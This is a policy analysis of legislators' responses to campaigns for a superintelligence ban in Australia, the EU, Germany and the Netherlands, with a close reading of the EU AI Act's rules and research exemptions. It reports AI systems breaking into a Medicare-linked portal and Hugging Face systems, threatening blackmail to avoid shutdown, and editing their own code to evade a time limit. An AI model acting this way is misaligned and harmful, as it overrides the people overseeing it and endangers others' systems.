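The group recorded Pocock's agreement without his reasons. A politician asked such a question in front of an audience has little time to think and may find it awkward to refuse, but Pocock had already written about the subject. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, attached to an earlier parliamentary report, warned of "significant risks to life as we know it" and to human civilisation. Some witnesses had compared AI to the printing press, which also alarmed people when it was new. Pocock answered that the press only spread human ideas, whereas AI can create its own. This is a reason to doubt that past technologies are a good guide to AI, but it does not settle whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system.

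### Petition EN7777 and the minister's reply

The volunteers had first petitioned the House of Representatives. Petition EN7777 was open for 30 days in September 2025 and attracted 168 signatures. Its signers wanted a law requiring every future frontier AI system, meaning the most advanced kind, to pass a rigorous independent safety evaluation. They also wanted the House to advocate an international treaty to pause frontier development until global safety mechanisms were in place.

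The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied in December. According to PauseAI Australia, he would not commit to mandatory evaluations or to advocating a treaty, and pointed to voluntary measures instead.

Ayres's public remarks in the same period help to explain the refusal. When Ayres (2025) announced the Australian AI Safety Institute, he said that AI could revitalise industry and raise living standards if people adopted it "properly and safely", and that the institute would let the government assess the risks over time. He also promised a national AI plan, which he told reporters in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* would focus on capturing the economic opportunities and spreading the benefits beyond the city centres. The government seems to have wanted to assess the risks before deciding whether it needed binding rules. That approach is reasonable if the risks grow slowly, but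 harder to defend if, as the petitioners feared, a dangerous system could arrive before the government had finished assessing them.

The government's wider policy is consistent with its position on the treaty. In its response to a Senate inquiry into the adoption of AI, the Australian Government said it aimed to embed accountability, transparency and inclusion in international norms and standards, while keeping those standards workable for Australian industry across borders. Such standards shape how companies build AI but don't stop them from building it, as a pause would. A government whose first concern is compatibility with its trading partners has little reason to propose a pause.

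PauseAI Australia argues that Australia is well placed to lead anyway. It cites the 1982 ban on commercial whaling, which Australia supported and later defended by taking Japan to court. It also quotes Alan Finkel, the country's chief scientist from 2016 to 2020, who wrote that Australia could certainly contribute to negotiating an "AI non-proliferation treaty". The whaling ban does show that a middle power can help bring about a prohibition and police it. It also shows the limits, because Japan lost the case in 2014 but left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Australia also gave up little by backing the ban, because it had already closed its last whaling station, whereas it hopes to earn a good deal from AI.

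### Andrew Leigh's answer on red lines

In February 2026, a volunteer went to a book event held by Andrew Leigh, an MP and assistant minister, and asked whether AI researchers' predictions of existential risk meant there should be red lines for AI development. According to PauseAI Australia, Leigh said yes.

Leigh's answer matters because he belonged to the government that had turned down the petition two months earlier, but it does not show that he supports a ban. It commits him to much less than Pocock's signature commits Pocock. Leigh could have had in mind, for example, a rule against AI that helps people make biological weapons, which would leave companies free to build superintelligence. The question did not mention a treaty, so he could agree with it and also support Ayres's reply.

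### A safety institute and a policy paper

PauseAI Australia's three main policy goals were an AI safety institute, a treaty and binding guardrails. It counted the announcement of the AI Safety Institute as the first it had achieved. In July 2026, Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, gave a speech about the institute, which by then was testing some of the most powerful models. He warned that AI systems were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and said the time to get ahead of this was while it was still confined to the laboratory.

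In June, an OpenAI model had already gained unauthorised access, outside the laboratory, to a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the public did not learn of this until September. The institute could test models that companies chose to show it, but companies did not have to report such incidents. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, welcomed the speech but argued that the government needed to be more ambitious.

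Kate Chaney, an independent MP from Western Australia, had been making a similar complaint for months. In April, the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic that included collaboration with the institute. Chaney (2026) called the memorandum a positive sign but objected that it dealt almost entirely with distant dangers, such as loss of control and biological weapons. "These risks matter, but so do the impacts we are already seeing today," she said, listing scams, misinformation and the effect on children's critical thinking.

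Chaney's discussion paper, *SEIZING THE REINS ON AI* (2026), followed in June, after she had consulted her constituents and 30 experts. It describes 18 policies under five goals. Two of the policies come close to the campaigners' concerns. She would fund the institute properly, since it received less than $8 million a year while its British equivalent received fifteen times as much. She would also require frontier developers to be transparent about their systems. Most of the other policies concern existing products and industries, including AI companion apps for children, deepfakes, and the taxation of foreign technology companies. She does not propose a ban on superintelligence or an international pause.

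Chaney accepts that the extreme risks are real, so her paper is a useful test of whether legislators who understand the danger will support a ban. Her constituents had given her other priorities. In a survey of her electorate, people were four times as likely to be concerned about AI as optimistic. The concerns they raised were mainly about their children, their jobs and the power of foreign billionaires, along with some "dystopian fears". As an independent who relies on local support, Chaney has good reason to start with the harms that voters can already see.

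The government was also beginning to change its position. On 10 July, Charlton suggested that the government was considering new regulatory powers, partly to deal with frontier risks (Kate Chaney, *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks*, 2026).

### The joint select committee

On 20 August 2026, the federal parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The opposition, the conservative Coalition, had proposed it. In their *Joint Statement* for the Coalition, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support and said AI posed "moral, strategic and economic challenges". According to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*, the terms of reference cover the adequacy of existing laws and the effects of AI on national security, productivity, competitiveness and living standards. They are broad enough to admit evidence about superintelligence, but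 neither the law firm nor the Coalition lists it as a topic.

According to GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), an online petition to Chaney, the committee had 14 terms of reference, and submissions were due only 16 working days after its creation. The petitioner suspected that Labor and the Coalition, whose members dominated the committee, had already decided its findings.

Then OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach, and the committee's first hearing, on 6 October, became an examination of the AI companies. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) quotes a submission to the committee in which Anthropic wrote that capabilities were "moving faster than the technical work needed to keep models under control". Anthropic argued that the industry therefore needed to slow down and that governments should impose safety obligations on it. In the same submission,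 the company asked Australia to let companies train frontier models there, to relax copyright law for that purpose, and to adopt such models faster for defence.

These requests are compatible if Anthropic thinks that development will continue anyway and that Australia is a good place to do it carefully. But slowing down is a much weaker measure than the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, and a legislator who heard only this evidence would have learned about the problem campaigners describe but not the ban they propose. Google, by contrast, argued against new rules, telling the committee that existing laws already covered AI and that Australia could become isolated from international standards if it went its own way.

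The day after the hearing, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* that it was disappointing that committee members had not put harder questions to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Brookes reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (2026) that when Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, the deputy chair, Senator Jonno Duniam, demanded to know why he had not sent the committee those questions.

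By then the committee had written to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, with early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). To train models in Australia, companies would have to give the security agencies early access to them. Placing experts inside companies is one of the more useful proposals for anyone worried about superintelligence, because they might notice a system escaping its developers' control well before an outside inspector could. The condition on training is weaker, because a company could avoid it by training its models in another country.

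Pocock objected to how the committee had produced the letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before it went out, suggesting changes and writing "fine" beside some passages. Pocock feared that the committee was serving a political purpose. Duniam and the committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, insisted that it was independent.

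### Mandatory evaluation without a treaty

On 10 November, Albanese announced a law to set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a regulator to enforce them. The companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they will have to carry out risk assessments. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI breaches, including one to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

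Eleven months after Ayres's reply, the government had conceded a large part, but not all, of the petition's first request. The petitioners wanted systems to *pass* an evaluation before release, which would let a regulator block a system that failed. Albanese said that companies must *allow* an evaluation. Parliament could still add a power to block systems when it considers the bill. The announcement did not address the petition's second request, for a treaty.

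The volunteers' 168 signatures did little to change the policy compared with the Medicare breach, in which a model broke into a government website. White describes the new rules as a response to the breach, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) places them in the context of worldwide unease over a string of hacking incidents. The breach also shaped the rules, which are strongest on security and reporting, the two things that had visibly failed.

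The committee published its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists among them the new safety regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, and payment for creators whose work companies use in training. The members also supported companies training their most advanced models in Australia, subject to conditions, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Neither article describes a recommendation to prohibit superintelligence, and a committee that supports such training is unlikely to ask for one.

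Pocock answered with a 69-page dissenting report. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, quotes him as saying that the major parties "are not taking the risks of AI seriously" and that their talk of gaining leverage over the companies was unrealistic. He called for a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue and a halt to all data centre approvals until strict rules were in place. The article gives his reasons as energy prices, drinking water, housing and jobs. It does not mention superintelligence, although Pocock had agreed a year earlier to sign a statement calling for its prohibition.

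## European legislators who signed, and those who pointed to the AI Act instead

Members of the European Parliament were still writing the AI Act when campaigners first called for a halt, and they have been able to cite it in response ever since. Canadian and Australian legislators who heard about superintelligence had no general AI law to cite.

### Twelve MEPs and the call for a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament responded with a letter titled "A call to action on very powerful AI". They shared some of the institute's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without saying which. They also wrote that progress had been faster and less predictable than policy-makers anywhere had expected,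 and that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it".

All 12 were working on the AI Act. Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei led the Parliament's work on the bill as co-rapporteurs, eight others followed it for their political groups, and two were responsible for other committees' opinions on it. They came from five groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. The letter was therefore close to a joint position of the people who would negotiate the law.

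The AI Act was still being negotiated in 2023. The draft dealt with specific high-risk uses of AI, and the MEPs conceded that it also needed rules for powerful systems that people could adapt to many purposes. They promised to add rules for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. Politicians who point to the Act now are relying on a law already in force, rather than on a promise to extend a draft.

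The 12 also wanted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit on principles for developing and controlling very powerful AI. They invited other countries, including undemocratic ones, to show "restraint and responsibility", and urged companies to keep control of what they were building, but none of these requests required anyone to stop developing AI.

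There was a good case for this answer. The institute had addressed its request mainly to the laboratories, which could legally ignore it, and any that complied would risk losing ground to the others. The AI Act was already two years into the legislative process. Once passed, it would be binding across the EU and apply to any company that wanted European customers. MEPs could amend the bill directly, which made it the best tool they had. Duties written into it would not expire after six months, and the MEPs hoped that other countries would use it as a model. Someone could accept these arguments and still fear a loss of control as much as the people who had called for the pause.

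The signers also had less principled reasons to prefer the Act. They had put a lot of work into it, and supporting a pause might have looked like admitting that the Act would not be enough.

The weakness of their answer was that it took effect slowly. The duties for general-purpose models did not apply until 2 August 2025, more than two years after the letter, according to *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the German federal government's written answer to a parliamentary question. Companies released several generations of models in the meantime. The six-month pause would also have ended before that date unless governments had extended it. Britain did host a summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It led to an international scientific report on AI safety, but the political declarations from this and later summits are not legally binding.

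The 12 MEPs were responding to a request for a short pause, and they mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction in their letter, so it is not evidence that they oppose a ban on superintelligence. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition in October 2025, the AI Act had been in force for more than a year, and the MEPs could no longer reply that they were about to write the rules.

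### Stuart Russell in Brussels

Benifei heard the argument for a halt again on 23 February 2026, when PauseAI met MEPs at the European Parliament. The main speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control," he said, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. He thought governments' failure to act might be remembered as their biggest moral failure ever.

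Russell said that most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent if companies build a superintelligence. That is higher than in two large surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, where the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording. But the survey questions were about advanced AI in general, and a researcher who answered 5 per cent might well have given a higher figure if asked to assume that superintelligence already existed. Even the lower figures are far above the risk any regulator would accept from a nuclear power station, the comparison PauseAI drew.

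Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, then asked the MEPs to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. Anticipating the reply of 2023, he said the AI Act was an important law but was not designed for the risk from a race to build superintelligence. He also expected them to object that the United States would refuse to take part, since a White House adviser had just told a summit in India that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Fournes answered that the Paris climate agreement had survived years of American resistance, and that European privacy law had changed how companies handle data around the world without American participation. Europe also had leverage, because the chips used to train the most advanced models depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, with optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany.

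PauseAI quotes replies from four MEPs, all sympathetic. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member, thanked Fournes for "sharing the worries I have" and called AI "a great servant but a terrible master". He also said that something terrible might happen "if we don't regulate the pace of development". Taken literally, regulating the pace goes beyond the AI Act, which sets conditions for companies but does not limit how fast they may develop AI. Kolář did not say what limit he had in mind.

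Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, came closest to the request. She said that political momentum was gathering "towards a moratorium on AI development", but did not say that she would support one herself. She also wanted to work with the heads of the AI companies on a framework, because the warnings were coming from them. Benifei repeated that loss of control was a real threat and said, "We need to deal with the risk." He had co-led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, so this suggests that he did not think the Act had solved the problem. Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, wanted a global approach and thought the EU could still influence how the world governs AI.

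PauseAI doesn't report any MEP making a more specific commitment, such as signing a statement or agreeing to propose a resolution or press the Commission for treaty talks. Its account doesn't give the number of MEPs who attended, and a campaign group has good reason to quote the most sympathetic ones. The account's title is still accurate, since the MEPs it quotes did acknowledge the danger. Doing so required little of them, as it had of those who signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023.

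The MEPs and their guests spent part of the discussion on autonomous weapons, inequality and jobs. The Canadian senators' session with Connor Leahy had also covered subjects other than superintelligence. Benifei said the International Monetary Fund predicted that AI would replace 60 per cent of roles in advanced economies. The Fund actually predicted that AI would affect that share of jobs, and it expected about half of those to benefit. An MEP who worries chiefly about employment may want strict rules on AI without having any view on superintelligence.

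After the meeting, about 100 people joined a demonstration outside the building, called by PauseAI to demand that the EU open negotiations on a global treaty to pause frontier AI. Opening negotiations would have been up to the Commission and the member states. MEPs could have publicly asked them to do so, but the four whom PauseAI quotes did not.

### One supporter in Germany

ControlAI had a German campaign statement for members of the Bundestag to sign, and in late April 2026 it listed one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. By signing, Mieves endorsed both the statement's extinction warning and its call for an international ban.

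It is less clear what Mieves thought he was asking his own government to do, because the page that displayed his name had the leftover line about Canada. The page also offered legislators a draft bill that ControlAI had already presented to the British prime minister's office. Mieves presumably agreed to the idea of a ban, perhaps after a briefing, but ControlAI did not publish his reasons. His support is interesting mainly because his party was in government, and nine months earlier that government had answered a question about a moratorium by citing the AI Act.

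One supporter is very few, but the campaign was new: ControlAI's report on 2025 described Germany as one of the countries into which the group was only then expanding. In Britain, ControlAI had needed a year to gather more than 110 supporters for a milder text. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the British total had passed 125 by the end of July 2026. It mentions that the group is active in Germany but gives no number of supporters there. Others may have joined Mieves since April.

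ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, but it does not break the figure down by country, so there is also no way to work out how many German legislators heard the case and declined. If it had met only a handful of members of the Bundestag by April, one signature would be a fair result.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence was open to anyone. It had more than 130,000 signatures by March 2026, according to *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, the home page of PauseAI's German branch. No sitting MEP seems to have attracted press attention by signing it, but with so many names, an MEP or a member of the Irish, Italian or Swedish parliament could have signed unnoticed. Counting only Mieves therefore gives a minimum for the EU, and the true number could be several times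 higher and still be small.

### What constituents heard back

Legislators who do not sign statements may still answer voters' questions on Abgeordnetenwatch, but no known reply there addresses a ban on superintelligence, perhaps because few people have asked. The site allows 200 characters for a question and 1,000 more for context, which is enough to ask whether a legislator would support an international ban. Campaigners sometimes suggest less direct questions. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety* also helps Germans prepare to phone a Bundestag office, and almost any legislator could say yes to its sample question for the call, "Do you support a national AI risk strategy?"

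In March 2026, PauseAI's German home page displayed three statements in German that read like politicians' replies to letters. It is unclear whether legislators wrote them, so we can't treat them as the positions of particular legislators. They do give an idea of the replies that a campaign for a ban was pleased to receive.

The first writer supports international initiatives to "define red lines for AI", outlaw autonomous weapons and create global safety standards. The writer would also like Germany to contribute research on how to control AI, and would like international transparency rules for especially capable models, which make sense only if companies keep building such models. A second writer wants binding international agreements to stop countries from racing to build the most powerful AI. This is close to the purpose of the treaty campaigners want, but the writer does not say whether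 the agreements should forbid anything.

The third also calls for red lines, in Europe and worldwide, around uses of AI that seriously endanger safety or human rights. Two of its examples, weapons without real human control and AI that manipulates people on a mass scale, are familiar from other campaigns. The last is "system architectures that cannot be controlled". If the writer meant this seriously, it would rule out superintelligence as ControlAI defines it, since that definition includes escaping human oversight. But the writer may have added the phrase just to complete the list.

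All three statements favour red lines, but none supports an outright ban. The campaign group itself demands an international agreement to halt superintelligence until it can be developed safely. Its page contains no German reply that cites the AI Act or rejects new limits, but the group would have little reason to display one. The clearest examples of those two answers come from governments.

### Questions in The Hague

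In September 2026, two Dutch legislators asked their government about the dangers of advanced AI. In *De veiligheidsrisico's van geavanceerde kunstmatige intelligentie*, Stoffer (2026) responded to the accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with people's lives, and to an Anthropic employee's warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Stoffer, who sits in the lower house for the SGP, a small Calvinist party, asked how the state secretary responsible for digital affairs judged such warnings.

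A fortnight later, Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, put more detailed questions to five members of the government. That summer, during an internal security test, OpenAI models had broken out of their limits and compromised other companies' systems, including those of the AI start-up Hugging Face. Nicolaï pointed out that national security law assumes a hostile person, group or state behind a threat. He asked whether it could also deal with a danger arising from the behaviour of a private company's AI system when nobody had intended harm. He also asked which Dutch and European authorities could order an immediate stop in such a case, and under which laws.

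Nicolaï challenged the government with a December 2024 assessment by the two Dutch intelligence services and the national counter-terrorism coordinator. They had judged that AI capable of taking control over people was "for now" no threat to national security. They thought it very unlikely to affect national security and expected more trouble from people who deliberately misused AI. Nicolaï asked whether the events of 2026 had changed their minds. The incidents weaken the assumption that trouble would come mainly from malicious users, though a break-in during a test falls far short of taking control over people.

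Neither man committed himself to a ban by asking these questions. But one was a Calvinist and the other an animal-rights campaigner, and their shared interest suggests that concern about losing control of AI was spreading across party lines in The Hague, as it had in Ottawa.

On 26 October, Cedar News' *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026) reported that the Dutch cabinet saw no merit in banning superintelligent AI. The British government had refused just as plainly a month earlier. Dutch legislators can still disagree, but ministers would have to negotiate any treaty. Without the cabinet's support, it would also be harder to use ASML's machines as leverage, as Fournes had proposed in Brussels, because ASML is based in the Netherlands.

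### Berlin's answer on a moratorium

The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) had put a similar question to the German government in July 2025, before there was an organised campaign for a ban on superintelligence. It was part of a set of 30 written questions that the government had to answer. The AfD cited two experiments. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The party said this had happened in 84 per cent of the scenarios. Anthropic had designed that test to leave the model few other options. In the other, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI altered its own code to get around a time limit.

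The AfD asked whether the German government was considering a moratorium on AI that could modify itself, to last until comprehensive legal and ethical rules were in place. The government answered this together with three other questions, saying that the AI Act already regulated AI models and that the Commission's AI Office supervised general-purpose models and watched for unforeseen risks. It planned no additional national rules. It did not say whether a moratorium would be a good idea.

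Part of the German government's answer is legally sound, because the AI Act sets common rules so that companies do not face 27 different regimes, and a German ban on selling certain models could have conflicted with it. But the AfD's question did not specify a purely German measure, and the government could have argued for a moratorium in Brussels or proposed an international one. The definition of a general-purpose model that the government quoted also excludes models used only for research before release, and a laboratory would probably first see dangerous self-modification in those models.

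The German government said international cooperation on AI rules was essential. It noted that no binding worldwide regulation of AI existed, and cited the Council of Europe's AI convention as the first binding standard in international law. It also described the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers. Germany already supported both, and the government did not suggest adding a prohibition to them.

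Some of the shorter replies did not address the questions. The AfD asked whether the government would make companies isolate, or "sandbox", experimental systems so that autonomous functions could not spread out of control. The government answered that the AI Act provided for *Reallabore*, regulatory sandboxes in which companies try out new products under an authority's supervision. These have little to do with containing a dangerous system. A year later, the Hugging Face attack showed why someone might want experimental systems isolated. When the AfD asked how the government classified systems that could rewrite their own code, the government referred to a forthcoming law that would determine which German authorities supervise AI.

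The government was asked whether independent ethics commissions would analyse the risks of new models before they were approved. It replied that general-purpose models need no approval under the AI Act. Their providers have to notify the Commission if a model poses a systemic risk, and a code of practice provides for outside evaluations of such models. Campaigners have since asked for much stricter rules. PauseAI Germany has proposed an international authority, and WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) calls for companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before they build or release them. Both demands would require companies to obtain permission, so a politician who answers either by citing the AI Act is offering only a duty to notify.

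## What the EU's rules for general-purpose models would do about superintelligence

Notification is the first of several duties that the AI Act places on the companies behind the most capable models. Politicians who cite the Act usually mean all of these duties, as does the European Commission. When journalists asked in September 2026 about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the development of AI, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The specialists Soares (2026) interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* were less sure, mainly because the law has the least control over a model before the company releases it.

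### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many other systems. A superintelligence of the kind campaigners describe would easily meet this definition. But the definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping, and much of the legal doubt about superintelligence comes from this and similar exclusions.

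The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

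Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Better training methods could produce a dangerous model with fewer operations, so the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, according to a summary of the Commission's guidelines by Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, and a Commission fact page describes the threshold as under review.

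The EU's rules have no class above general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as the most advanced models at a given time, or others with an equivalent impact. The class therefore changes as the technology advances and has no fixed relation to human ability. The provider of a superintelligence would have the same duties as the provider of a model that had just crossed the threshold, although it would presumably have to do far more to fulfil them.

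Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's recitals, which explain its reasoning, assume a provider can know this before training ends, because companies reserve computing power long in advance. The Commission should therefore hear about a very large model early, but the company does not have to wait for an answer before it starts training.

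### What a provider must do about loss of control

Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four further duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack. The risks it must assess include those that may stem from the model's development, sale or use, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. The word "development" is the best evidence in the binding part of the law that the duties begin before release.

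Recital 110 mentions loss of control cautiously, though the article itself does not. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers that deserve attention, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not bind anyone on its own. The European Commission's later *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* is more direct and lists loss of control, with biological weapons and cyber attacks, as a risk of large-scale harm that providers must address.

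The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains most of the detail. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. The chapter describes this risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is very close to what campaigners fear. It lists deception, self-improvement and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes. The Code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and Connor Leahy and others expect a company to reach superintelligence by automating that research.

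Signatories may "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the measure quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). If the risks are too high, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce them before proceeding. It can keep the model off the market, restrict access or withdraw it, and add safeguards, and it must then assess the risks again.

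On paper, this is a conditional halt on development. A company that followed the Code strictly and found that it could not keep control of its next model would have to stop until it could. The main difference from what campaigners want is that the company itself sets the criteria for acceptable risk, within the Code's guidelines, and makes the first judgement. It needs neither the scientific consensus nor the public support that the Future of Life Institute demands in its statement. If the companies are as over-optimistic as Leahy believes, one of them could apply the Code in good faith and still go ahead.

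The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined to in 2025. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can propose its own way of doing so. The Commission would then have to argue about the method as well as the result.

### What the Commission can order

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Future of Life Institute, which is asking for a ban on superintelligence and runs one of the most widely used websites on the AI Act, describes the procedural rules in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rules have been in force since 10 August and cover how a provider must grant access to its model and how it can answer preliminary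 findings.

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request that a provider mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the AI Office may first open a structured dialogue. If the provider then offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

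A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could therefore have to pay up to €1.2 billion. A company that expected superintelligence to transform the world economy might find even a fine that large tolerable.

A larger problem is that restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to the EU market. They would take a model away from European customers, but the company could go on running it in California. An order to mitigate might go further, because Article 93 does not list the measures that mitigation can include. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that it could include cutting off a model's internet access until the provider had dealt with a safety problem. By the same reasoning, the Commission might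 ask a provider to pause training. But it would be relying on a very general phrase to halt research in another country, and the provider would almost certainly challenge the Commission in court.

Evaluating such a model would also take considerable expertise. The AI Office had 140 staff some months before its powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

### A model twelve times over the threshold

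Suppose that an American company trains a model with 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, the words and pieces of words that it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Roughly two of them go into making a prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The total is

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

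or twelve times the threshold. The model would cross the threshold after about 1.7 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens, with more than nine-tenths of the training still to come.

If the company intends to sell the model in the EU, its duties are fairly clear. It knows the size of the planned training run before the run starts, so it should notify the Commission by then or soon afterwards. It must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and appoint a representative in the EU. It also has the four duties of Article 55, and if it has signed the Code, it must assess the risk of losing control during training. After the launch, it must report serious incidents, and the Commission can evaluate the model or have it withdrawn.

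None of this prevents the company from building the model. If the tests came out well, it could train another model with a thousand times as many operations and repeat the same steps.

Most entries in the table's second column become uncertain if, instead of selling the model, the company uses it only on its own premises in the United States to write software and do AI research.

| Duty or power | Model sold in the EU | Model kept for internal use in the United States |
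|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | Yes, within two weeks of knowing that training will cross the threshold | Doubtful |
| Document the model and summarise its training data (Article 53) | Yes | Probably not |
| Evaluate, mitigate, report incidents and keep the model secure (Article 55) | Yes | Disputed |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Yes | Nothing on the market to restrict or recall |
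| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Only if one of the duties applies |

### The exemptions for research

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Without such a rule, even student experiments might require paperwork. But a superintelligence would exist in a laboratory before anyone sold it, and if it could escape, it could do so from there. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, concludes from the exemption that the Act regulates only models that a company places on the EU market.

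Recital 97 makes this less certain. It exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, so the company in the example could not rely on this exemption. It would instead rely on the recital's next sentence, which excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

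Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the most thorough case that the Act covers internal use. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company creates an AI system when it connects a model to the tools needed for internal work. Once it puts that system into service, Recital 97 treats the model as on the market. On this reading, the research exemption ends when the company's own staff begin to use the model, which can be long before any customer does. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

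Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. To show where the boundary might lie, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The AI equivalent might be a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study how deception arises. A model that designs the company's next commercial model would fall outside the exemption. He admits the comparison is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and a discovery made for its own sake can end up in a product a year later.

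Even if Pistillo is right on every point, his arguments would bring a company under the Act only if it had some connection with the EU, such as engineers in Paris who use the model or an office in Dublin that receives its output. Without one, the company in the example would probably remain outside the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also extends the duties to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A company that used its secret model to build the one it sells in Europe might therefore be covered, though it is unclear how essential the secret model would have to be.

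### How far the Code reaches back

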